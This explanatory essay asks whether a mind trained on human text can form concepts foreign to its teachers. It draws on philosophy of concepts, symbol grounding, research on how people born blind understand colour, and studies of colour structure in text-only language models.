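# Can a mind taught by humans come to think in ways foreign to them? Experience, language and new concepts

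## The question and the terms it needs

Whether a mind can come to think in ways foreign to the people who taught it is a question for philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence research. It has become a practical question with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of mostly human writing. A related question is how much a mind can learn from words alone about things it has never experienced, such as the colour red or the taste of salt.

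People wrote nearly all of the text that a language model learns from, using the concepts they had, so it is hard to see where the model could get a concept that none of them had. Yet human pupils regularly end up with concepts that their teachers lacked. Johannes Kepler learned of the Copernican system from Michael Maestlin at Tübingen and moved to Prague in 1600 to work under Tycho Brahe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*. In the astronomy he inherited, spherical shells called orbs carried the planets. Kepler introduced the term orbit for the path that a planet follows through space as a result of physical causes. *Kepler's move from orbs to Orbits* (Goldstein and Hon, 2005) traces the new meaning to his *Astronomia nova* of 1609 and calls the concept revolutionary.

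The parallel with a language model is imperfect, because Kepler could look at the sky. But text also contains records that their authors could not explain. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, presents a thought experiment in which a model has read only texts from before 1601 and must predict each position of Mars that Brahe will write in his journal. Training would favour whatever inside the model worked out when Mars would appear to turn back, although Brahe never found the law. A learner can therefore get better at predicting human text by knowing more than its authors did. It still might not arrive at anything like an orbit, because a well-adjusted scheme of circles upon circles also predicts planetary positions. A note on the same page concedes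 that models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Concepts, whole and partial

A concept is a mental capacity to sort things into a kind and draw inferences about that kind. Someone with the concept of a cat can tell cats from foxes, and if they hear that the neighbours have a cat, they expect it to have claws and be interested in mice. Calling the capacity mental implies nothing about consciousness.

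Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main options: mental items that thoughts are built from, abilities, and abstract objects (roughly, the meanings of words). The definition above is closest to the ability view. It is practical because one can test sorting and inference in a child, a blind adult or a machine without first settling what goes on inside. Critics reply that something inside must produce the ability, and that the best explanation of it will probably include mental items after all. The definition is compatible with that reply, since it only specifies what the explanation has to account for.

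A capacity of this sort can be partial. Someone who has read about saffron but never eaten it knows that it is costly and yellow, and would suspect a very cheap jar of it. But if she were served two plates of rice, one with saffron and one with turmeric, she could not pick out the saffron by its taste. The psychologist Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), separates discrimination, which is judging whether two things are the same or different, from identification, which is giving a thing its right name, and both of these from describing things and responding to descriptions. This reader can handle descriptions of saffron and can probably discriminate, since she will notice that the two plates taste different, but she cannot identify saffron by taste.

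The taste of saffron is a sensory concept, which people normally acquire by perceiving instances, as they do with red or salty. What blind people know about colour raises the same issue on a larger scale. But partial concepts are also common outside the senses. Rey (1998) reports in *Concepts* that people arguably have the concept of water because they interact with H2O in certain ways and defer to experts on how to define it. Most of them could not do the chemistry. So it is often better to ask which instances a learner can sort and which inferences they can make than to ask whether they have the concept.

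A worldview is a mind's concepts together with its basic beliefs and its sense of what is relevant. A man who reads omens in birds and a neighbour who thinks this is nonsense both know what an omen is, and may even agree on what a lone magpie is supposed to mean. They differ in what they believe and in whether they notice the magpie. A worldview could therefore be quite foreign even if every concept in it was familiar. A learner could also pick up one foreign concept and keep the rest of its worldview much as it was.

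### Representation and grounding

Inside a neural network, a representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for an input. Map coordinates similarly use two numbers to stand for a town, and neighbouring towns have similar numbers. A language model represents tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "-ing", with much longer lists of numbers that no person assigns. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar patterns. This is distributional learning, which means learning about words from the contexts they appear in. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could identify.

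Networks that process images work on the same principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how their first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer specifying them, so it could in principle learn features that no person has in mind. Whether such a feature amounts to a concept depends on what the network can do with it, and a cluster of nearby numbers alone is not enough.

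Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. In a cloakroom, ticket 47 stands for a particular coat because the attendant has hung a matching tag on that coat. The relation between the ticket and the coat is reference, and the tag plays the part of grounding because it secures that relation. If the tag were removed, the ticket would no longer stand for the coat.

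Harnad worried that a machine that works only with symbols can connect them to one another but not to the things they stand for. He compared its position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every unfamiliar string of characters leads only to other unfamiliar strings. He thought this would be difficult for someone who, like a code-breaker, already has a first language and some experience of the world, and impossible for a learner with no first language. His remedy was to tie the elementary words to perception. A learner reliably calls horses "horse" on seeing them, and further words can then inherit the connection.

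Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that writers have meant by grounding, including a word's connection to the thing it refers to (referential grounding) and its connection to perception and movement (sensorimotor grounding). They complain that the literature often conflates the five, and they consider referential grounding the central problem for language models. The distinction leaves open whether a learner that has never tasted salt could have a word connected to it.

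### How far a model's teachers are human

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as a repeated procedure. The network turns the text so far into patterns of numbers and gives a probability to every possible next token. A program then compares this prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make that token more probable and the others less probable. By the generation of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the text ran to hundreds of billions of words.

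Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results and does not require it to imitate human examples. The model takes an action, receives feedback on whether the action helped it towards a goal, and improves by trial and error over many attempts (Fortune, 2026). With language models, the feedback may come from people who compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. It may also come from checkable results, such as when a program tests whether the answer to a sum is right or a piece of code runs correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger.

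People have a different role in each of these stages. In pretraining, the model has to match what a person wrote. When people judge answers, they only need to recognise a good one, which is easier than writing it. When results can be checked, people choose the task and the test, and a solution that no person would have thought of can earn the same reward as the textbook one.

So "its teachers are human" is truer of some models than others. It is most nearly true of a model that has only been pretrained on text. It is less true of a model that has then been trained with rewards for results, depending on how far the rewards move it from what it first learned. Game-playing systems can depend even less on human teachers. AlphaGo began with human games of Go and then played against itself, while its successor AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and its own games, and became stronger than AlphaGo.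 Even so, people chose the game and decided what counts as winning.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind, wants to carry this approach beyond games. Fortune reports that many have long seen him as one of its most dogmatic proponents, and that he argues nothing else could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge. He has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. One of its backers, the British government's Sovereign AI (2026), says the company aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. An investor's description of this goal is not evidence that the company can achieve it.

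### Three grades of foreignness

A concept that the teachers lack may be more or less foreign to them. It is new but stateable if they could define it in words they already have. "Zebra", Harnad's example of a word that inherits its grounding, can be defined as a horse with stripes. Someone who knew horses and stripes could, in principle, recognise a zebra at first sight from that definition.

How many new concepts are like this depends partly on what concepts are made of, which philosophers dispute. According to the classical theory, a concept is built from simpler ones that together define it, as "unmarried" and "man" define "bachelor". If that were true of all complex concepts, a learner that built new concepts from its teachers' old ones could always, in principle, explain them to its teachers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that attempts to find such definitions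 have a poor record, and philosophers still cannot agree on one for knowledge. So fewer concepts may be stateable than the zebra example suggests.

A concept is new but teachable if the teachers cannot yet put it into words but could learn it from examples or practice. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) use the phrase "alien, but learnable" for chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters. Whether a concept is teachable also depends on the learner. The researchers chose champions because they had the best chance of following the program, and a beginner might have learned nothing from the same lessons.

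An unlearnable concept is one that the teachers could not acquire by any teaching. People cannot give an example of a concept they are unable to acquire themselves, so the clearest comparison is with another animal, such as a dog, which no training will give the concept of a prime number. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that there may be concepts human beings never acquire, either because of their intellectual limits or because the sun destroys them first. Only the concepts beyond those limits would be unlearnable in the sense used here, since people might have learned the others with more time. Peacocke is arguing about what concepts are, and he offers no evidence that any particular concept is beyond people.

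The borders between these grades are not sharp. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. An English speaker can understand some of it from that definition, but perhaps needs to spend a few evenings with Dutch people to understand the rest. A concept may also change grade, since people who learn something by practice sometimes find the words for it afterwards.

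The answer to whether a mind taught by humans can think in ways foreign to them may therefore differ for each grade, and so does the evidence one could hope for. A new definition that people can read and use settles the question for one stateable concept, and a successful lesson settles it for a teachable one. A failed lesson proves much less, because the concept may have been unlearnable, the teaching may have been bad, or there may have been no concept to teach.

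### From people to the learner, and back

Hewitt and colleagues draw human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping regions. People may want to teach machines the human concepts outside the overlap and learn the machine concepts outside it, so teaching has to go in both directions. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even apparently shared concepts would differ on close inspection. They illustrate these claims but treat them as a premise and do not set out to prove them.

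Teaching a concept to a model and learning one from it involve different obstacles. A concept that people teach may depend on an experience the model has never had. When people learn a concept from the model, they may have no word for it or lack the skill to follow the lesson. Success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. For example, a model that never learned what salt tastes like might still give chemists a useful new definition.

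The first direction is also easier to check than the second. People who teach a concept already have it, so they can test whether the learner sorts examples and draws inferences as they do. When the concept is the machine's, they lack that standard and must work from the machine's behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a general pattern unknown to human players lay behind AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They write that people have yet to understand what that pattern was.

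## What words can tell a person who lacks a sense

People who have never seen colour still hear and read about it every day. Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about how much they could learn this way, and psychologists have tested the question since the 1930s. Words convey far more about colour than most of the philosophers expected, but there are parts of colour knowledge that nobody has shown words can convey.

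### Why experience seemed necessary

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke tells of a blind man who worked hard, with the help of books and friends, to understand the names of colours. One day the man boasted that he now knew what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke argued that a definition works by listing the parts of an idea. The idea of a rainbow has parts, so someone who knew the colours but had never seen a rainbow could learn what it was from a description of its shape, size, position and order of bands. Locke thought scarlet was a simple idea with no parts to list, so a person could acquire it only by seeing something scarlet.

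In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) retell another of Locke's examples, in which a blind person learns that marigolds are yellow but thinks "yellow" refers to their texture. This is a bolder claim than the one about scarlet, because the person is wrong about what sort of property a colour is, and a few questions would reveal that mistake. It is hard to test whether the man with the trumpet can imagine a colour.

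David Hume took a similar view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that every simple idea copies an earlier sensation or feeling, so nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having tasted one. But he allowed an exception. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one would notice a gap if he saw the others arranged from darkest to lightest, and Hume believed the man could fill it from his imagination. Hume thought the case too unusual to justify changing his rule.

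The exception may matter more than he allowed. The man succeeds because he knows the shades on either side, and a friend could describe the missing one to him as halfway between them. So words may lead a person to a new sensory idea if he already has similar ones, but a man born blind has no ideas of colour to start from.

Bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and listening to the echoes. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel points out that a person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in his mouth learns only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. However much he learned about sonar, he would not know what it is like for the bat. Nagel still proposes looking for concepts that would explain seeing to someone blind from birth. He expects little from comparisons between the senses, such as Locke's trumpet, but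 thinks it might be possible to describe the structure of perception, even if the description left something out.

Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) introduces Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from a black-and-white screen. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at ripe tomatoes. Then she leaves the room and sees colour for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion, though philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

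David Lewis replied in "What Experience Teaches" (1988) that Mary gains abilities rather than information. Information, in his sense, rules out possibilities, as the news that it is raining rules out a dry afternoon. Mary's new abilities are to remember the experience of red, imagine it, and recognise it when it comes again. We don't expect a lecture to teach these abilities, any more than we expect one to teach someone to ride a bicycle.

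Lewis's reply explains much of what seems obvious about Mary. Before her release, she could have found the one red tomato in a bowl of green ones by using an instrument or feeling for the ripe one, and afterwards she can do it by looking. Lewis also noticed that people who believe in non-physical facts face the same difficulty. Even if such facts exist and Mary's course included lessons about them, she still would not know what it is like to see red. He argued that the problem is with lessons themselves, whatever their subject.

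Earl Conee's "Phenomenal Knowledge" (1994) replies with a case much like Hume's missing shade. Martha is very good at imagining a shade that lies between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she learns that it is exactly midway between burgundy and fire red, so she can now imagine it. Conee argues that until she does, she does not know what it is like to see cherry red, so knowing what it is like cannot be the same as having the ability. A defender of Lewis could answer that Martha has only part of what Lewis required, since she has no experience of cherry red to remember. The defender could also say that she already knows what seeing cherry red is like, as people know a tune they are not humming. This answer seems weaker, because people have heard the tunes they know, while Martha has never seen or imagined cherry red.

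Lewis and his critics agree that lessons would not have shown Mary what red looks like, but they disagree about whether what she lacked was a fact. Their arguments don't rely on evidence about real blind people, whose knowledge of colour is a separate question.

### The charge of empty words

In the twentieth century, a worry like Locke's arose in the education of blind children. The psychologist Thomas Cutsforth read words to them and asked them to list the attributes of the things named. Children born blind mentioned visual attributes in 48% of their answers, and children who had lost their sight later did so in 65%, according to Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues (2012) in *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*. Critics call such talk verbalism. Cutsforth believed that it seriously harmed children's development by cutting their thinking off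 from their own perception.

His figures show how often the children used visual words, but not whether they understood them. Susanna Millar tested understanding more directly by reading pairs such as "ball–round" and "snow–black" to children aged 8 to 13, who judged whether each pair was right. Children born blind made errors on 4% of the pairs and sighted children on 2%, and all the blind group's errors came from its youngest children. The blind children took longer to reject wrong pairs. Millar also observed that sighted people learn much of what they know second-hand, and that nobody needs to have seen a dragon to understand the word.

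A later study by Harley was less favourable. It found that many blind children could define words for things that they then failed to identify by touch. But Harley often gave them miniatures, and Chauvey and colleagues point out that a child may know cows well and still not recognise a figurine of one. In their own study, they asked ten adults born blind, ten who had lost their sight later and ten blindfolded sighted adults to describe their parents. The adults born blind mentioned visual things as often as the sighted adults did, and they mentioned sounds more often, so talking like sighted people had not displaced what they knew through their own senses.

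*Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, examines how blind children come to understand visual words. Kelli, a blind three-year-old, had given "look" a meaning that fitted the way she perceived. When told to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children in blindfolds turned their faces upwards. She tapped an object when told she could touch it but not look at it, and explored it with her hands when told she could look.

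Kelli treated colour differently. By the age of four she knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive it, as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues recount in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). So she was not making the mistake Locke predicted with his marigold, because if she had taken colour for a texture, she would have expected to feel it.

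Such words may still be harder to learn without sight. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared parents' reports on 36 blind children and 72 sighted children matched for vocabulary size. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". But before they turned two, some children in the study were already saying words for things they could not perceive.

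Adults born blind and sighted adults give nearly identical ratings of how similar visual verbs such as "stare" and "glimmer" are. But Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, warn that blind people may understand these verbs through senses they do have. Staring takes effort and attention, and a light can flicker or hold steady much as a sound can. Deaf people can likewise draw on other senses to understand sound. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment in which deaf signers felt sounds as vibrations and could describe 95% of them.

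Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, tested this idea with 25 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people. Participants memorised phrases such as "to see a guitar" with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Blind people's memory for the phrases about seeing was better when their hands were behind their backs, while posture did not reliably affect sighted people's memory for them. An effect of posture in blind people fits the idea that they connect seeing with handling things, but the researchers had predicted the opposite effect, so the result is hard to interpret.

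Colour is a stricter test of what words can do, as Ostarek and Bottini argue, because no other sense detects it.

### How blind people arrange the colours

Isaac Newton arranged the colours in a wheel, with similar hues side by side and violet joined back to red. In 1978 Marmor asked 16 college students who had been blind from birth to judge how similar colours were, using only their names. She then applied multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that maps items so that those judged more similar are closer together. The students' map roughly matched Newton's wheel.

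Armin Saysani and colleagues used the same method in 2018 with people born blind, people who had lost their sight later, and sighted people. Participants rated how similar pairs of colours were. The maps from the two blind groups had three dimensions and resembled each other, and the pattern suggested that blind adults sort colours by temperature. Phrases such as "red hot" and "icy blue" would help them do this.

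A map of similarities based on what people say can be mostly right and still have gaps. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match tones of different pitch to named colours. People born blind made choices similar to those of sighted people, but did not distinguish red from green. Even a perfect map might not show which experience goes with each place on it, a problem known as the inverted spectrum.

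Men with red-green colour blindness are a useful comparison because researchers can test them with both words and colours. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier experiments that did this. When colour-blind people arranged the names of colours, they separated red from green, blue from yellow, and dark from light. When they arranged patches of the same colours, the contrast between red and green collapsed. They had learned from other people about a difference they could hardly see.

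A person can know how colours are related without using that knowledge. Kim, Elli and Bedny describe a study in which blind and sighted people judged how similar common objects were. Their judgements had correlations above 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. But the blind participants were less likely to take colour into account, even those who correctly reported that bananas are yellow. Two people can thus agree on a fact about colour while only one finds it relevant, which is a difference in worldview more than in concepts.

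### Colour facts and colour reasons

Kim, Elli and Bedny's study compared 20 adults born blind with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by similarity of shape, skin texture or colour. The blind group's sorting correlated with that of the sighted group tested in the laboratory at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans because they are white, and pigs with flamingos because they are pink, but the blind participants made no such groups.

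Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. If blind people mainly memorised descriptions, colour ought to have been the easiest thing for them to learn, because when the sighted participants put their piles into words, they agreed most on how to describe colour and least on how to describe shape. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is, since a bird can be white like a swan or black like a crow. The blind participants seem to have tried to infer colour this way too, because their colour piles weakly followed the animals' biological relationships and the sighted participants' colour piles did not.

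Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) make their main point in the title of their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. Sighted people could easily tell someone what colour an animal is, but they may rarely do so. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, likewise remark that few writers will state the obvious, such as that strawberries are red. They also report that statistics about which words occur together in large bodies of text predicted blind participants' colour judgements slightly and sighted participants' judgements not at all, so blind people may learn some animal colours through distributional learning. Blind people may both infer what they can and pick up the rest from remarks that are too rare to teach them much.

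The same laboratory then asked whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults for the usual colours of 54 objects. The blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted participants did, as Locke would have expected.

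To test inference, the researchers next asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how likely two randomly chosen objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two lemons would probably match, that two cars probably would not, and that two stop signs would, because colour matters to a stop sign's function. With real objects, the blind participants drew a somewhat weaker contrast between things like lemons and things like cars. The researchers also described invented objects from an imaginary island, and for these the contrast was nearly the same in both groups. Perhaps memories of actual lemons helped the sighted participants with the real objects but not with the invented ones.

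In the last part of the study, the participants explained why objects have their colours. Four people classified the explanations by type, such as a natural process, a convention, or someone's taste, without knowing which group each came from. Blind and sighted people gave similar explanations. The psychologist Marina Bedny, the senior author, argues that this contradicts the idea that someone born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow but not understand colour more deeply. The science writer Emma Barratt adds that the knowledge almost certainly came from language, and that the blind and sighted participants live in the same wider culture. Blind people in a society that talked about colour differently might reason about it differently.

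Hauptman, Keil and colleagues made the test more demanding by asking how many colours an object was likely to have. People are unlikely to tell a blind person how many colours a fairy tale book has. The researchers put together 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help only one object serve its purpose. The participants were 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults, of whom 40 served as a reference group.

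Blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with the reference group's, compared with 0.72 for the other sighted participants. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that needed them. A blind participant reasoned that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful. The two groups agreed less about how much the objects in a pair would differ. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people rely partly on memory here, and blind people more on what the maker would have wanted. A text-only version of the language model GPT-4 also gave estimates similar, but not identical, to people's.

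In these studies, blind people were less sure of the facts about colour but understood the reasons behind them about as well as sighted people did. This seems to be the reverse of what Locke expected, since he thought a blind person could memorise facts about colour but not understand them. The explanation may be that a reason covers many cases. Someone who understands that manufacturers choose car colours to please buyers can infer something about the colours of many other products, but learning that flamingos are pink doesn't help anyone work out the colour of pigs.

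### Two stores of colour knowledge

Brain imaging suggests that sighted people store some of their knowledge of colour in the same form as blind people, and some in a different form. Young (2019) explains in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* that, for sighted people, sensory concepts such as "red" and abstract ones such as "justice" involve different parts of the brain. Alfonso Caramazza's group scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people. He said in an article from Harvard (2019) that in the blind group, "red" activated the same areas as "justice". He said these areas belong to a part of the brain that gets its information through language, but added that the answer was still far from definitive.

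Xiaoying Wang and colleagues compared blind and sighted people's knowledge of objects' colours in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020). An area towards the front of the left temporal lobe held information about those colours in both groups, while other areas held it only in sighted people. Dutriaux and Bottini describe the same division in their summary of two imaging studies. In sighted participants, activity in V4, a region of the visual cortex that processes colour, reflected how similar colours were. In blind participants, only activity in regions associated with abstract knowledge reflected this similarity.

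If this is right, a sighted person knows that roses are red in two ways, one based on seeing them and one based on language and inference. A blind person knows it in the second way. Blind people's knowledge of colour would then be a kind that sighted people also have, not a poor substitute for theirs.

These studies show that activity in an area goes along with colour knowledge, but not that the knowledge depends on it. Colour also seems to be more than just another abstract concept for blind people. Campbell and colleagues point out that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which names something they cannot perceive, than to "freedom", which names something nobody can perceive. Both responses differ from the response to "rain", which a blind person can feel and hear.

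### When the experience comes late or is new

The philosophers' arguments depended on what happens when a person finally has the missing experience. William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by looking if he suddenly gained sight. Molyneux thought not, and Locke agreed.

In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Richard Held and colleagues tested a version of this question with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth until surgeons treated their eye conditions. Within two days of the operation, each patient examined a shape built from large toy blocks and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt the first shape and chose by touch, and 92% of the time when they saw it and chose by sight. When they felt it and had to choose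 by sight, they were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients might not yet have seen the blocks as solid shapes. They could have matched one sight to another by comparing outlines or patches of light, which would not have helped them match a sight to something they had held. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about the link between touch and sight than it appears to be. Either way, the patients who took the test again did much better within days or weeks, so they needed some experience, but not much, to connect what they saw with what they had felt.

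The experiment tested shape and touch, so it is only indirect evidence about words and colour. But handling an object teaches a person its shape in far more detail than most descriptions would. If that did not let the patients recognise the object on sight, we would not expect a verbal account of red to let Mary recognise red at once. She might work it out if someone handed her a tomato and she remembered that tomatoes are red.

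In 2025 a few people saw a colour that almost nobody else has seen. The human eye has three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible, and each type responds best to a different range of wavelengths. These ranges overlap, so any ordinary light that excites the middle type also excites at least one of the others. To stimulate the middle type alone, James Fong, Hannah Doyle and colleagues mapped the cones in a small patch of each participant's retina, tracked eye movements, and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the middle cones (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, 2025). They named the colour olo, after the code 0, 1, 0, which stands for a signal from the middle cones and none from the other two.

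The five people who saw olo described it as a blue-green more saturated than any they knew. They also compared it with the purest natural colours of a similar hue, and could make the two match only by diluting olo with white light. This was better evidence than the descriptions, because it placed olo outside the normal range of human colour without depending on anyone's choice of words. The result fell short of the theoretical ideal, since some of the light reached neighbouring cones. The vision scientist John Barbur disputed that olo was a new colour and considered it a more saturated green.

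For someone who has not seen olo, the description works rather like a description of Hume's missing shade. It gives the nearest familiar colour and the direction to go from there. But the missing shade lies between two colours that the man has seen, whereas olo lies beyond the most vivid teal the reader has seen. A reader can picture a dull teal, then a vivid one, and try to imagine a further step. The experiment did not test whether anyone can picture olo in this way. A blind reader would also learn from the description where olo belongs among the colours.

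### Which parts of colour knowledge words carry

Associations are the easiest part to pass on, as long as people mention them. Jonauskaite and colleagues asked 64 men with red-green colour blindness and 66 other men which of 20 emotions they connected with each of 12 colours. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 when the men read the colours' names and at 0.80 when they saw the colours. The severity of a man's colour blindness made no difference. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early in life even share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. Associations that people seldom put into words, such as the colours of particular animals, reach blind people much less reliably.

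Blind people can also learn from words how similar colours are to one another. Their knowledge of these similarities is weak in places, but for the main hues it is good enough to support correct judgements about colours that nobody has compared for them. They can also learn the causes of colour and draw inferences from them. This last result is the most impressive, because the participants applied their understanding to imaginary objects, so they could not have memorised the answers.

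There is no evidence that a verbal description alone has ever enabled someone to recognise a colour by sight on first seeing it, and the cases of newly sighted patients make it seem unlikely. But a blind person can sort things by colour in another way. She can hold a talking colour detector against a shirt, hear that it is red, and use what she knows about red to decide what to wear with it. She can then both sort and infer, so she has the concept on the definition used here, although her sorting depends on the device.

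That leaves knowing what it is like to see red. If Lewis was right, this consists only of being able to recognise, remember and imagine the experience. If Jackson's original argument was right, there is also a further fact to know. The experiments cannot decide between them, because they measured how people match colours and answer questions about them, and a person might do both correctly whether or not there was such a fact. Words may convey a little of what an unfamiliar colour looks like to people who already see some colours, as they would to the man who is missing one shade of blue, but nobody has found a way to do this for a person who has never seen any.

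## How colour and taste reach a language model through text

A language model trained only on text has less to go on than a blind person, who can use touch and hearing to work out what a word for a sight might mean. Such models have still learned a good deal about how colours relate to one another and something about tastes, but less about smells and bodily movements. Much of the difference seems to depend on what people write down.

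### From a perception to a pattern of numbers

Colour enters text when people describe what they see. A traveller who watches a sunset and writes that the sky was orange chooses the word partly because of the light that reached her eyes. In a different light, she might have written "red" or "pink". Millions of other writers make similar choices, so colour words are not distributed randomly in text. "Red" appears near "fire" more often than "blue" does, because more fires look red.

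In pretraining, a model has to predict these choices. After "the embers glowed", a model that gives "red" and "orange" high probabilities and "blue" a low one will usually make smaller errors than a model that treats all three alike. Training reduces such errors, and because "red" and "orange" suit many of the same sentences, the model comes to represent them with similar patterns of numbers. The network never receives light, so its information about light comes from the words that writers chose.

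To see how this works, suppose someone counts how often each of three colour words occurs within a few words of "fire", "sunset", "sky" and "ice" in a small body of text. The counts here are invented.

| | fire | sunset | sky | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| orange | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Words that appear in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar those directions are. When the numbers are counts, it ranges from 0, when the two words share no contexts, to 1, when their arrows point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two rows column by column, adding the products, and dividing the total by the lengths of both arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

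The squares for "red" are 64, 16, 1 and 0, which add up to 81, so its length is 9. "Orange" also has length 9, and "blue" has length 18. The products for "red" and "orange" are 32, 28, 4 and 0, which add up to 64. Dividing 64 by the product of the two lengths, 9 × 9, gives 0.79. The same steps give 0.48 for "orange" and "blue" and 0.15 for "red" and "blue".

Orange therefore falls between red and blue, as it does in a rainbow, even if the person counting doesn't know what any of the words mean. "Blue" is about twice as common as the others in this text, but this doesn't affect the result because cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the arrows. Revealing Newton's colour wheel would take more than three colour words, and more contexts.

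Real text is messier, because "orange" also names a fruit and "the" occurs near almost every word. Researchers often replace the raw counts with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. A language model predicts words instead of keeping a table of counts, but Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* describes the model's numbers for a word in much the same way, as a record of the words that appear near it.

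### Colour words in models that had only text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared human colour vision with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only models that are now long out of date. For the human side they used CIELAB, a colour space that gives each colour three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. Distances in this space correspond to how different two colours look to people. The researchers worked out the average position of each of 18 common colour words from an earlier survey, in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They then put each word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's representations of the word.

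In one test, the researchers measured how similar each pair of colour words was in the model and how similar the two colours were in CIELAB, then compared the two rankings. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every comparison and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. In these sentences BERT reached 0.24 at best, which means the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, and ELECTRA reached 0.23. The match was modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, so it was not due to chance. It came mostly from broad groups of colours. BERT placed violet near purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but it did not reliably put the colours within a group in the right order.

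Abdou and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a chip's three coordinates from the representations of the names people gave it. The formula explained about three-quarters of the variation in the coordinates, beyond what it explained when the researchers scrambled them. But the chips share a small set of names, so a formula that linked each name to its usual coordinates could place a new chip from the mixture of names people used for it, even if the representations held no information about hue. The similarity test is therefore better evidence, although its score is lower.

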